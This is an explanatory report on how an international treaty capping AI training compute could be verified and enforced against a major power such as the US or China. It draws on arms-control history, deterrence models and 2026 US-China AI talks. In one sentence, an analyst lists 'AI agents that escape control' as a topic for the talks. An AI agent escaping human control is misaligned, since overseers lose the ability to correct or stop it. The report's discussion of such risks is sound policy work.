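# Enforcing an AI treaty when a major power breaks it

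## Treaties, inspectors and the proposals for AI

An international AI treaty would be an agreement among states to limit the development of the most capable AI systems, most likely by capping the computation that anyone may use to train one. Most proposals copy arms control, in which rival states agree to limit their weapons. The parties accept a limit, inspectors check that everyone keeps to it, and the parties punish any violator. This assumes that the other parties are able to punish the violator. The United States and China, the two leading states in AI, both have nuclear weapons and very large economies, and either could resist or retaliate against almost anything the other parties did to it. This report calls a state in that position a "major power".

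Suppose such a treaty is in force and inspectors report that several thousand AI chips have gone missing from a data centre in a nuclear-armed state. A second site uses far more electricity than its declared work requires, and two engineers have told the inspectors that a model well above the permitted size is being trained there. The government denies everything and says it will treat any interference with its data centres as an attack. The training run will finish in perhaps ten weeks. Someone else must decide how to respond, because the inspectors have no power to do so.

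Inspectors carry out verification, which means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party keeps its commitments. Enforcement is whatever the other parties then do to stop, reverse or punish a violation.

### Who does what under two existing treaties

An inspected treaty works in four steps. The parties agree on a limit, each declares what it holds, inspectors compare the declaration with what they find, and somebody responds if the two don't match. The usual models for an AI treaty are the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which covers nuclear weapons and has been in force since 1970, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997. Each has an inspectorate, an international body that checks compliance on the ground.

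| Step | NPT | CWC |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Non-nuclear states promise never to acquire nuclear weapons; five recognised nuclear powers keep theirs and promise to negotiate towards disarmament | Every party gives up chemical weapons and destroys its stocks |
| Declaration | Non-nuclear states report their nuclear material and facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Every party reports weapons, production sites and relevant industry to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) |
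| Inspection | IAEA inspectors measure the material and compare it with the accounts | OPCW inspectors visit declared sites; a party can also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site |
| Response | The IAEA's board, made up of governments, reports non-compliance to the UN Security Council | The conference of member states can suspend a party's rights, recommend collective measures and bring grave cases to the Security Council |

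Inspectors report what they find and leave enforcement to states. An IAEA inspector can establish that nuclear material is missing, but a board of governments decides whether that amounts to non-compliance, and only the UN Security Council can order every UN member to impose sanctions, or authorise force. Any of the Council's five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) can block such a decision alone with a veto.

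Those same five are the nuclear powers that the NPT recognises, and the treaty requires much less of them than of other members. Only non-nuclear states have to accept IAEA inspection. Each of the five has made what the agency calls a voluntary offer, in which the government lists civilian facilities it is willing to open and the IAEA chooses which to inspect. Inspectors can visit an American reactor only because the United States agreed to it, and their visits have no bearing on how many warheads it has. IAEA inspection, the best-known inspection system in the world, is therefore a poor precedent for the states where an AI treaty would most need inspections.

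The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model for an AI treaty. The United States and Russia accepted the same declaration and inspection requirements as every other party, and no party has the right to refuse a challenge inspection. The hardest cases still go to the UN Security Council.

The IAEA and the OPCW offer members rewards as well as scrutiny. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) points out that the IAEA supports peaceful nuclear energy and the OPCW supports peaceful chemistry, and suggests that an AI agreement could attract members by sharing safe applications in the same way. Members would then have something to lose, although a country that already builds the best models itself would not lose much.

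### Secret violation, open breach and lawful withdrawal

Defection means ceasing to keep an agreement's limits, and a state can do it in three ways that call for quite different responses.

The state in the opening example is committing a **secret violation**, in which a state breaks the limit while claiming to keep it. The other parties' first problem is proving it. Missing chips might be a bookkeeping error, an engineer might be lying, and any government that would rather not act can call the case unproven. Demands for access and explanation make sense at this stage. The secrecy also gives the other parties a little leverage, because a state that hides a violation must have something to lose from exposure, such as its reputation or its rivals' continued restraint.

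In an **open breach**, the government announces that it is training the forbidden model, or expels the inspectors and lets everyone draw the conclusion, so nobody has to prove a violation. The other countries' options then depend on breakout time, the interval between the decision to break the limit openly and possession of the forbidden capability. Two years would give them time to negotiate, impose sanctions or start building their own models, but most of the usual responses would be too slow to matter if they had only ten weeks.

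**Lawful withdrawal** does not violate a treaty. The NPT lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The CWC has a similar clause with a 90-day notice period. Leaving does not excuse earlier violations, but a state that gives notice, waits out the period and only then starts training has committed no violation that the others could punish. The notice period is the only warning the other parties get. They can offer the state better terms to stay, prepare to match what it builds, or threaten it without a legal basis.

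A government could cheat, deny it when the inspectors report it, expel the inspectors, and then give notice that it is withdrawing from the treaty. A treaty designed only to deal with cheating would have little to offer once the inspectors were expelled.

### Why the proposals count chips

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Engineers measure the total computation in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), and the typical proposal caps that total. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) include such a cap in their draft agreement on superintelligence (AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks).

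A treaty would ideally forbid dangerous capabilities or require each developer to show that its system is safe, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think AI safety is not yet understood well enough for that. They instead use the size of the training run, measured in FLOP, as a proxy because it sometimes correlates with risk and outsiders might be able to check it.

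Proposals for verifying an AI treaty focus on hardware, because anyone can copy code, while chips are physical objects and few companies can make the advanced ones. *When the world's at stake*, published by War on the Rocks, notes that data centres and their power supplies are also visible from outside. Scher and Thiergart nevertheless advise tracking the chips rather than relying on finding secret buildings, because distributed training allows many separate sites to work on one model. A government could try to hide a forbidden training run by spreading it over clusters of, say, 5,000 chips each, so inspectors might have to watch fairly small sites too.

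A FLOP ceiling also becomes less protective over time, because better algorithms let developers get the same capability from less computation. A limit that was cautious when the treaty was signed may permit something dangerous a few years later. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, that proving a model took fewer than some number of operations does not establish whether that number was the right limit.

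### How inspectors would check, and where the research stops

Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that declared computing was what its owner claims and checking that there is no undeclared computing. Undeclared computing could be unreported work in a known data centre or any work on chips that nobody has reported.

The low-tech way to track chips is for inspectors to visit, count them, and install cameras so that none leave unnoticed. In the high-tech version, servers around the world send signals to each chip, and the delay in its answer shows roughly how far away it is. Each chip signs its answers with a secret key, but anyone who extracts the key can fake the chip's location.

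Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. The main idea is compute accounting, in which inspectors compare the computing a data centre could have done with the work they can confirm. Suppose, for illustration, that a data centre has 10,000 chips, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm that 7 million went on permitted work, 200,000 remain unexplained. For chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, that remainder comes to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which may be safely under the ceiling. But a state that exploited the same margin at twenty such data centres for six months could hide about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in the range of the largest training runs of 2023.

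Inspectors could confirm the permitted work by re-running samples of it in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, though no such facility exists yet. Changes to the hardware could also make a forbidden training run physically harder. Scher and Thiergart like the idea of connecting 128 chips to each other at high speed while restricting the group's link to the outside, so that it can serve text to users but cannot exchange enough data for joint training. Another proposal puts a secure processor next to each AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then retrofit it to existing hardware.

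Baker and colleagues arrange all this into six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance without the others:

- security features inside the chips
- taps on the data passing between chips
- sensors that record things like power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

The three layers that depend on people could start soonest, but their reliability is unknown because it depends on how many staff know about a violation and how loyal they are. A country could probably circumvent the three technical layers until much more research is done. Scher and Thiergart likewise say that most of the methods in their report need years of development, but they think many agreements could feasibly be verified even at short notice, because physical access can often substitute for missing technology.

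Major powers have been reluctant to grant inspectors physical access. War on the Rocks cites the failed talks on a complete nuclear test ban. The treaty signed instead, in 1963, did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection.

In 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé asked what should come after a violation is detected. Scher and Thiergart deliberately leave that question aside, and their scope statement lists enforcement among the "other aspects of international agreements" that the report does not take up. Baker and colleagues address it briefly, suggesting that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action that works through the chips themselves. It is reasonable to study detection separately, since a violation has to be noticed before anyone can punish it. But Scher and Thiergart assume committed political support for the agreement and some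 participation from the countries under inspection, and a government that has decided to break the treaty openly no longer provides either.

### Where the talks stand in December 2026

No treaty binds the United States, China or any other country to limits on training runs, chips or the capabilities of AI models. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not limit computation.

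Washington and Beijing have a dialogue on AI, which came out of their Beijing summit in May 2026. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) observed at the time in *Before the first AI crisis*. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, China announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while the United States at first put out no matching statement. The first session took place in September as part of trade consultations, according to China's Commerce Ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Xi Jinping visited Washington, and both governments put the arrangement in writing. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts side by side, and they are nearly identical. Under both, the countries will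 exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again by November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. (The American text uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and not in the narrower sense above.)

Measured against the four steps, an incident channel is at most a limited form of declaration, though it may still be useful. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst who spoke to The Indian Express, expects the dialogue to do best on incident notification, AI agents that escape control, and misuse by criminals or other non-state actors. These are presumably easy starting points because neither government wants such incidents, and cooperating on them doesn't require punishing anyone.

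Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a plan to exchange methods for testing models before release, with no commitment to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). After the meeting, he said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This would extend a November 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that humans would keep control of decisions on nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks includes the new agreement. China's account mentions human control over AI but no specific military limits, according to the Czech outlet Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's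 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not say what the guardrails would contain, or when or how they would be set up. Earlier that week, in Shenzhen, he had said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and on 16 November his Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. These positions do not strictly contradict one another, but they seem unlikely to lead to a treaty with inspectors soon.

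Researchers have gone further than their governments. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum published a paper in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* on how the United States and China might turn AI safety goals into specific claims that each could check. The paper, by a group of Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), discusses human oversight, technical proofs, and monitoring through the computing infrastructure. The researchers present it as groundwork for dialogue that commits neither state to anything, and they stress that the methods vary in maturity.

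Two other efforts are sometimes mistaken for international limits. The White House accord of September 2026 is a set of promises by American companies, and no other state is a party to it. The companies have until 31 December to hire an outside auditor, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. Britain, which takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies this month, wants governments to have a safety "pact" ready for the leaders' summit in Manchester in November 2027. Few people know what form the pact would take, and Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, summarising a report by Politico, says that Prime Minister Andy Burnham would need both Washington and Beijing to approve it.

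## When the threat to punish a violator is believable

A government may gain from violating a treaty even if inspectors prove the violation. In a RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection deters a government only if it also expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. He repeated the argument for a wider audience in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961, when the proposed ban on nuclear tests was the main arms control question and most of the debate was about how to detect a hidden test.

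A threat is credible to the degree that the would-be violator expects the other side to carry it out. Iklé thought even a very good inspection system would fail against a state that believed it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction. The phrase is quoted here from *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001), an American defence analyst's rereading of Iklé's article. A state discourages a reaction by getting others to decide against it, as the nuclear-armed government in the opening example does when it says it will treat interference with its data centres as an attack. It circumvents sanctions by trading with countries that haven't joined them. It absorbs a penalty by accepting it in order to get what it wants.

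Iklé considered most of the possible reactions to a violation weak. He called world opinion "so impotent", partly because "memory is so short". Economic and political sanctions might restrain a cautious government but would do less against an adventurous one, and the injured country might drop them to protect a policy it cared about more. International organisations could help keep up the pressure, but a violator could also exploit their weaknesses. He concluded that sanctions probably wouldn't work without military measures behind them. He mainly meant building weapons, since the risk of nuclear war already made attacking the Soviet Union almost unthinkable.

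Iklé divided the military measures by their purpose. Restorative measures are meant to regain the position that would have existed without the treaty. For example, if the Soviet Union tested in secret, the United States would resume testing too. Iklé expected these measures to be weak deterrents, and summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". The worst that can happen to the violator is the arms race it would have had anyway, and it may have a head start.

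Punitive measures go further. The injured country takes the violation as evidence of aggressive intent, gives up on negotiated restraint, and spends enough on arms to leave the violator worse off than if it had never signed. This should deter better, but Iklé called it a "double sacrifice" for the punishing country, which has to pay for a larger military and also accept a more dangerous competition. Before anyone cheats, that country must be visibly willing to do both.

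Restoring the balance isn't always possible either. Roberts points out that the United States gave up its biological weapons unilaterally in 1969 and was not going to rebuild the arsenal even after Russia broke the treaty banning them. A government that signs an AI treaty because it thinks superintelligence is too dangerous for anyone to build would have the same problem, since restoring the balance would mean building it.

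### The arithmetic of deterrence

A simple model makes Iklé's point exact. Let p be the probability that the other parties detect a violation and q the probability that they respond once they have detected it. The violator gains G if it goes unpunished and loses L if it doesn't. Punishment arrives with probability pq, so violation pays when

(1 − pq)G > pqL.

Deterrence therefore requires q to be greater than G / [p(G + L)]. The table gives the minimum q for a punishment of L = 30. All the numbers are illustrative.

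| Gain from violating | Detection p = 0.5 | Detection p = 0.95 | Detection p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G = 10 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| G = 100 | No response is enough | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| G = 1,000 | No response is enough | No response is enough | 0.97 |

With a small prize and good inspectors, a roughly one-in-four chance of a response is enough to deter a violator. With a prize of 100, the violator has to believe that the probability of a response is about 0.81, and perfect detection would lower that only to 0.77. Better inspection is still worth paying for when inspection starts out poor, as the first column shows. But a treaty that already has a 95% chance of catching a violator gains very little from better sensors if nobody is likely to act on what they detect.

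The model also shows why restorative measures are weak. If they only return the violator to where it would have been without a treaty, L is zero, and the violator can expect to gain from breaking the treaty unless detection and response are both certain.

Making the punishment (L) heavier to compensate for a doubtful response probably lowers the chance of a response (q), because other governments are least likely to carry out the heaviest punishments of a major power. If p is 0.95, the prize is 100, and the violator puts q at only 0.3, L would have to be about 250.

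The inequality assumes that a punished violator loses its gain, G, which makes deterrence look easier than it is. Sanctions can't untrain a model, so a violator may keep G even if it is punished. In that case, it benefits from violating whenever G > pqL. With a gain of 100 and a punishment of 30, it comes out ahead even if detection and punishment are both certain.

Lippitz and Strait (1989), in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, worked out a fuller version at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. They combine detection and response into one probability, on the assumption that the inspected state doesn't much care about evidence that leads to no response. They also allow for false accusations, which the simpler inequality leaves out. Let x be the chance that the other side acts if the state cheats, and y the chance that it leaves the state alone if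 the state complies. Score undetected cheating as 1 and punishment while innocent as 0, with the value of being caught (V2) and the value of accepted compliance (V3) somewhere between. The state then does better by complying if

x(1 − V2) + yV3 > 1.

With illustrative values of V2 = 0.2 and V3 = 0.6, the left side is 1.26 when x and y are both 0.9, so the state complies. If the other side instead acts on thin evidence, it might catch 95% of cheating but leave an innocent state alone only 30% of the time. The left side then drops to 0.94 and the state cheats, even though the other side catches more cheating than before. The state also cheats if the other side is too cautious, since the left side is only 0.91 when x is 0.4 and y is 0.99. Other governments will probably err towards caution with a major power, because a mistaken accusation could do them so much harm, and a violator would expect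 them to.

Iraq shows the opposite error. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) recounts that Iraq destroyed most of its undeclared weapons soon after the 1991 Gulf War without letting inspectors verify it, then obstructed them for years. After invading in 2003, the United States and its allies found that virtually all of the banned weapons were gone. Before the invasion, according to Roberts, American leaders had hinted that sanctions would stay until Saddam Hussein fell, even if inspectors declared the country free of banned weapons. A government that expects punishment whether or not it complies has little reason to cooperate with inspectors.

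### Why the other parties might let it go

The model so far treats q as a given number, but q depends on what the other parties would choose after a violation. Suppose, for illustration, that the punishing country would lose 40 in trade and retaliation if it imposed sanctions, and 25 if it tolerated the violation. Even if it was sincere when it threatened sanctions, it will do better by tolerating the violation. If the violator can work this out too, q falls towards zero and the size of L no longer matters.

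The punisher may also need to consider other potential violators. If giving in would encourage further violations that add 20 to its losses, its total loss from giving in would be 45, and sanctions would be worth imposing. Roberts worried that a definitive failure to bring Iraq and North Korea back into compliance would convince other governments that arms control had no real force.

Every country shares those wider harms, but the countries that impose sanctions bear the cost of doing so. Countries far from the violator may see no threat to themselves. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and that East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's.

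Roberts was in some ways more hopeful than Iklé. By 2001 there were dozens of agreements instead of one proposed test ban, and many had their own bodies for handling disputes. Governments had also become better at imposing sanctions together. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States, credited sanctions with helping to bring about the 1994 deal. All five permanent members of the Security Council had joined the main treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. But Roberts thought the underlying problem had hardly changed. He found few cases in which anyone had restored compliance except through a change of regime, as in Russia.

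His hopes also depended on who the violators were. The worst cases in 2001 were isolated states such as Iraq and North Korea, which he thought made concerted action at least possible. He looked to the permanent members of the Security Council for that action, while admitting that they kept disagreeing and that Russia and China had compliance problems of their own. This doesn't help much when the violator is one of the five permanent members. It can veto the Council's response, and it has enough trade, allies and weapons to make other countries hesitate to respond without the Council.

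Koch and colleagues examined Iklé's question in four cases: Germany after 1919, a Soviet radar built in breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, Iraq, and North Korea. They think the most important factor may be which side cares more. In Germany, Iraq, and North Korea, the violator generally had much more at stake than the enforcers, who got tired of the dispute or wanted to trade again. The Soviet Union knew that the United States would probably see the radar and expected a reaction it could tolerate. The United States held out for years until the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar, and this was the only one of the four cases resolved both peacefully and successfully.

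It was also the only one involving just two parties, and Koch and colleagues infer that bilateral agreements are easier to enforce, because allies would probably have wavered. This is plausible, but it's one case, and they acknowledge that Moscow might have resisted longer if Gorbachev hadn't come to power. Their other main finding is that the threat of attack or occupation probably worked best in three of the four cases. This is worse news for an AI treaty, because nobody could threaten the United States or China as France could threaten Germany in the early 1920s.

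### Retaliation in kind

If one side stops complying, the other can punish it by stopping too, which requires no coalition or Security Council vote. Iklé had little faith in this punishment because it is a form of restoration, but he was thinking about a single violation. When two states expect to deal with each other indefinitely, losing all future cooperation can be a heavy penalty.

The standard illustration is a repeated game. In each period, two rivals choose whether to comply or cheat. Each gets 3 if both comply and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If they played only once, each would do better by cheating whatever the other did. If they play indefinitely, each can comply until it finds the other cheating, then cheat in every later period.

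How well this works depends on the discount factor d, which is how much a payoff in the next period is worth compared with the same payoff now. A government with d = 0.9 values next year's 10 as much as 9 today. Suppose it takes k periods for the victim to notice and respond. A state that always complies gets 3 in every period, worth 3/(1 − d) in total. A cheater gets 5 for k periods and 1 in every period after that, worth (5 − 4dᵏ)/(1 − d). Compliance is at least as good if

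3 ≥ 5 − 4dᵏ, which means dᵏ ≥ 0.5.

For compliance to hold, d must be at least 0.5 if the victim responds after one period, and at least 0.79 if it responds after three. A government that discounts the future by about 5% per period (d = 0.95) would keep complying even if a response took 13 periods. Two patient rivals can therefore restrain each other without an outside punisher, even if each is fairly slow to catch the other cheating. Such an agreement is self-enforcing because each party prefers to keep it as long as the other does.

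The result depends on the cheater falling back to 1 once the victim responds. That's a fair description of many arms races, in which a few hundred extra missiles give a temporary lead and the rival builds its own. But suppose the lead lasts, and the cheater gets w in every later period instead of 1. The condition becomes

dᵏ ≥ 2/(5 − w).

With w = 2, dᵏ must be at least 0.67. With w = 3, it would have to reach 1, which is impossible for any government that discounts the future at all. If cheating brings a permanent lead worth 4 per period, the cheater gets more than a complying state both before and after the response. A more patient government then has more reason to cheat, because it puts more value on a lead that never ends.

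Even an uncertain advantage raises the required d. A one-in-three chance of getting 4 forever, and otherwise 1, is worth 2 on average. With a response lag of three periods, the required d rises from 0.79 to 0.87.

Nobody knows whether the first state to build superintelligence would gain a permanent lead. Supporters of a treaty often fear that it would. If they are right, retaliation in kind is weakest against the violation they most want to prevent. Retaliation could still work if the other side responded before the lead became permanent, so much depends on AI breakout time. In the opening example, the rival would have ten weeks to stop the training run or catch up.

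### Watching closely enough to respond in time

Rivals seldom agree to monitor each other closely, even though earlier detection would shorten the lag. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because a workable deal must reveal enough for the other side to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspected state becomes easier to attack or overthrow.

In their model, one state may secretly try to arm, and success shifts the balance of power for good. The other state can offer it better terms in return for restraint, and can withdraw them if it sees cheating. Consider a deal without inspectors, in which each side relies on its own intelligence. In any period a secret effort succeeds with probability λ, at which point everyone knows. If it fails, the other side spots it with probability τ. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal is possible only if

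d[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ dλW − c,

where S is everything the two sides save by avoiding conflict or an arms race, W is how much better off the newly armed state would be than one that had been caught, and c is the cost of trying. The left side is the most that the cheater stands to lose, weighted by the chance of losing it. The right side is the temptation.

Raising τ helps only up to a limit. Even with perfect intelligence, the left side can't exceed dS, so if the expected prize is large enough, no amount of monitoring will preserve the deal. This agrees with the table above, where better detection stopped helping once the gain was large.

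Even where more transparency would help, the inspected state may have good reason to refuse it. Coe and Vaynman think Iraq did. Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them in its attempts to overthrow him. The great powers had similar trouble between the world wars, when Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union mostly limited weapons that each could count from outside, and accepted inspectors only in the rare cases where the risk seemed mild. Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of all the world's arming in the past two centuries.

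Finkelstein (1962), in *Arms inspection*, noted that Soviet military strength depended far more on secrecy than Western strength did, so the same inspection would have hurt the Soviet Union more. He quoted Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, telling a disarmament conference that secrecy and disarmament were "fundamentally incompatible". Finkelstein doubted that the United States would find inspection easy either, because of its industrial and commercial secrets.

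AI data centres would be a hard case because the same building may serve both civilian and military users. An inspector who learned enough to rule out a forbidden training run might also learn how the country's best models work or where to aim a missile. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma that states may want to restrain a military technology without limiting its valuable civilian uses. The neutral data centre is one attempt to limit what inspectors learn, since they would re-run samples of work there to check a computation without seeing everything else.

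The trade-off can also change over time. In later work on domestic politics, Vaynman argues that uncertainty created by a new leader or social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

Coe and Vaynman explain well why rivals refuse inspectors, but they worry less than Iklé about what happens once monitoring is good enough. They write that each side will then detect the other's cheating immediately and respond, so neither has to trust the other. But in their own model, responding also hurts the state that does it, and when no deal is in place, the threatened state sometimes tolerates its rival's arming. Even if a major power accepted inspections good enough to catch cheating, other states might not act on what the inspectors found.

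### Whether states comply because they fear punishment

The focus on punishment may be misplaced. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in the early 1990s that states generally keep their agreements and that enforcement has little to do with it. They argued that states usually fall short because the text was ambiguous, the government lacked the capacity to do what it had promised, or social and economic conditions had changed beyond its control. They would have the parties solve the problem together, through better dispute settlement, technical and financial help, and more openness about what everyone is doing.

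They contradict Iklé on one point, arguing that a high probability of discovery would deter a deliberate violator whatever the prospect of sanctions, because it reduces the benefit the violator can expect. This makes sense when the benefit depends on secrecy, as it does for a state hoping to surprise a rival that is still complying, but less sense when the state can complete its project after being discovered.

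Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally good but dispute the inference that enforcement is therefore unnecessary. They imagine a school board member who supports cutting orchestra rehearsals. She hears equally few mistakes from her own district's orchestra and from one in a district that kept its music budget, and decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra that rehearses less may be playing easier music. Governments also choose what to attempt, and they seldom spend years negotiating agreements they expect everyone to break, so high compliance may reflect how little the agreements demand.

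Downs and colleagues define the depth of cooperation as how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Shallow treaties need little enforcement because states gain little by breaking them. To show how the need for enforcement grows with depth, they model two countries that each start with tariffs of 100% and have a discount factor of 0.95. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% tariff cut. A cut of about 37% requires both sides to respond to a single violation by giving up on cooperation forever, and no threat of retaliation can sustain a deeper cut, however much both countries would gain from it.

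Major powers provide some evidence for each side. According to Roberts, the United States was formally in breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than two years because Congress had not passed the necessary legislation. This is the sort of administrative failure Chayes and Chayes have in mind, and bombing or sanctioning the United States over it would have been absurd. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, counts eight nuclear arms control agreements that the United States signed with Moscow through 2010. It puts the parties' commitment to arms control first among the factors that matter. The two governments also set up a standing commission to discuss compliance, much as Chayes and Chayes would recommend, but one US defence secretary called it "a diplomatic carpet" under which Soviet violations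 were swept.

But many of those agreements look shallow. Koch and colleagues doubt that the ABM Treaty or the limits on offensive missiles negotiated in the 1970s brought the United States significant security benefits. Coe and Vaynman find that the superpowers mostly limited what they could already monitor, which is at least consistent with agreements that required little of either side. The 1987 treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles is harder to dismiss as shallow.

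Neither group has a representative sample. The record that impressed Chayes and Chayes omits treaties that governments expected to fail, while Koch and colleagues studied only violations. Koch and colleagues reply that very few arms control agreements of the past century were never violated. The two camps also agree more than they seem to. Chayes and Chayes point out that sanctions usually work best against economically vulnerable and politically weak countries, and that only major powers can impose them alone. They take this as a reason to rely on persuasion, whereas Downs and colleagues would take it as a reason to expect only shallow agreements between major powers.

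How much enforcement an AI treaty needs therefore depends heavily on where the parties set the limit. If they capped training runs above anything the United States or China planned to attempt, most violations would probably be accounting confusions that a commission could resolve. A cap low enough to keep both countries from building superintelligence would require each to give up something it might otherwise want badly, and no two major powers have ever kept an agreement that demanding through persuasion alone.

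## The Baruch Plan and the dispute over the veto, 1946

In 1946 the United States proposed an agreement of this demanding kind for atomic bombs, when no other country had any. The UN had created an Atomic Energy Commission in January to work out how to keep atomic energy peaceful, and the United States needed a position to take there. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, asked five consultants for one. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, chaired the group, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They spent about seven weeks on *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians usually call the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

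### Warning without punishment

The consultants first considered inspection and unanimously concluded that it couldn't work on its own. Making reactor fuel involves many of the same steps as making bomb material, so inspectors in a nationally owned plant would have to judge what its owners intended. Guarding a single plant of the type that separates bomb-grade uranium might take 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. The consultants doubted that good scientists would want such a job. They also thought a country that suspected its neighbours of cheating would be tempted to start its own secret programme.

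The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own all dangerous atomic facilities, from uranium mines to the plants that produce bomb material. Countries and companies could run safer reactors under licence, with fuel that the Authority had made unsuitable for bombs. This would make violations much easier to recognise, because any government that mined uranium would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the uranium was for. A ceiling on AI training runs has the same advantage, because inspectors don't need to know why someone exceeded it.

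A government could still send soldiers into the Authority's plants on its own territory. The consultants admitted that the Authority couldn't stop this and that any UN guards would be "little more than a token". They relied instead on spreading the Authority's plants and stockpiles among many countries, so that a government that seized the local ones would reveal its intentions while its rivals still had similar plants at home. The Authority would also keep as little bomb-ready material as it could, so that the violator would need time to turn what it had seized into weapons.

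The consultants wanted warning signs early enough for other nations, "alone or in concert", to take "appropriate action", but they did not specify what that action should be. The other nations could start making bombs too, a restorative response in Iklé's later terms. This was a weak deterrent but a believable one, because a frightened country would build bombs to protect itself even if it had not promised anyone to punish the violator.

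The plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the outset, and the consultants wanted the country to remain relatively secure if the plan collapsed. Acheson's committee estimated that disclosing the information needed for the first negotiations might shorten another country's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year.

### Baruch adds penalties

Bernard Baruch, a financier and presidential adviser, was chosen to present an American plan to the UN. His team worried about the lack of punishment for violations. After a discussion with Oppenheimer at Baruch's home in April, team member John Hancock noted that everyone had known what Germany and Japan were doing before the war but had failed to prepare. He also doubted that Americans would launch an atomic attack because another country had broken the rules, and he called this "the crux of the issue".

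Baruch spoke on 14 June. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces the speech, in which he kept the international authority but asked for "condign punishments", meaning fitting ones, for violators. The treaty would set penalties for five offences:

- illegally possessing or using an atomic bomb
- illegally possessing or separating material for one
- seizing the Authority's plants or property
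- wilfully interfering with its work
- running dangerous projects without its licence

No country would have a veto over these penalties. Baruch said he wanted to remove the veto only for atomic violations, mainly because he thought they would leave too little time for a long debate. A government that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only after the controls were working and the punishments were in place.

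Baruch was vague about the punishments. He said they should be as serious "as the nations may wish", and suggested that the UN could also hold individuals responsible, as the Allies were then doing at Nuremberg. He did not say which country would act if a government refused to submit. By November, according to Acheson, Baruch's staff were trying to fill this gap by reading the UN Charter's right of self-defence as an obligation to act.

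### Gromyko's ban and the December vote

Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet answer five days after Baruch's speech. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled home that evening that he had proposed a treaty in which countries would promise never to use atomic weapons, stop producing them, and destroy all stocks within three months. A committee would then consider policing and sanctions. He stressed unanimity but did not explicitly address the veto. A newspaper report of the time, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, adds that each country would have six months to pass laws with severe penalties for violations. Such laws might deter a rogue company, but each government would be responsible for enforcing them, even if it was building bombs itself.

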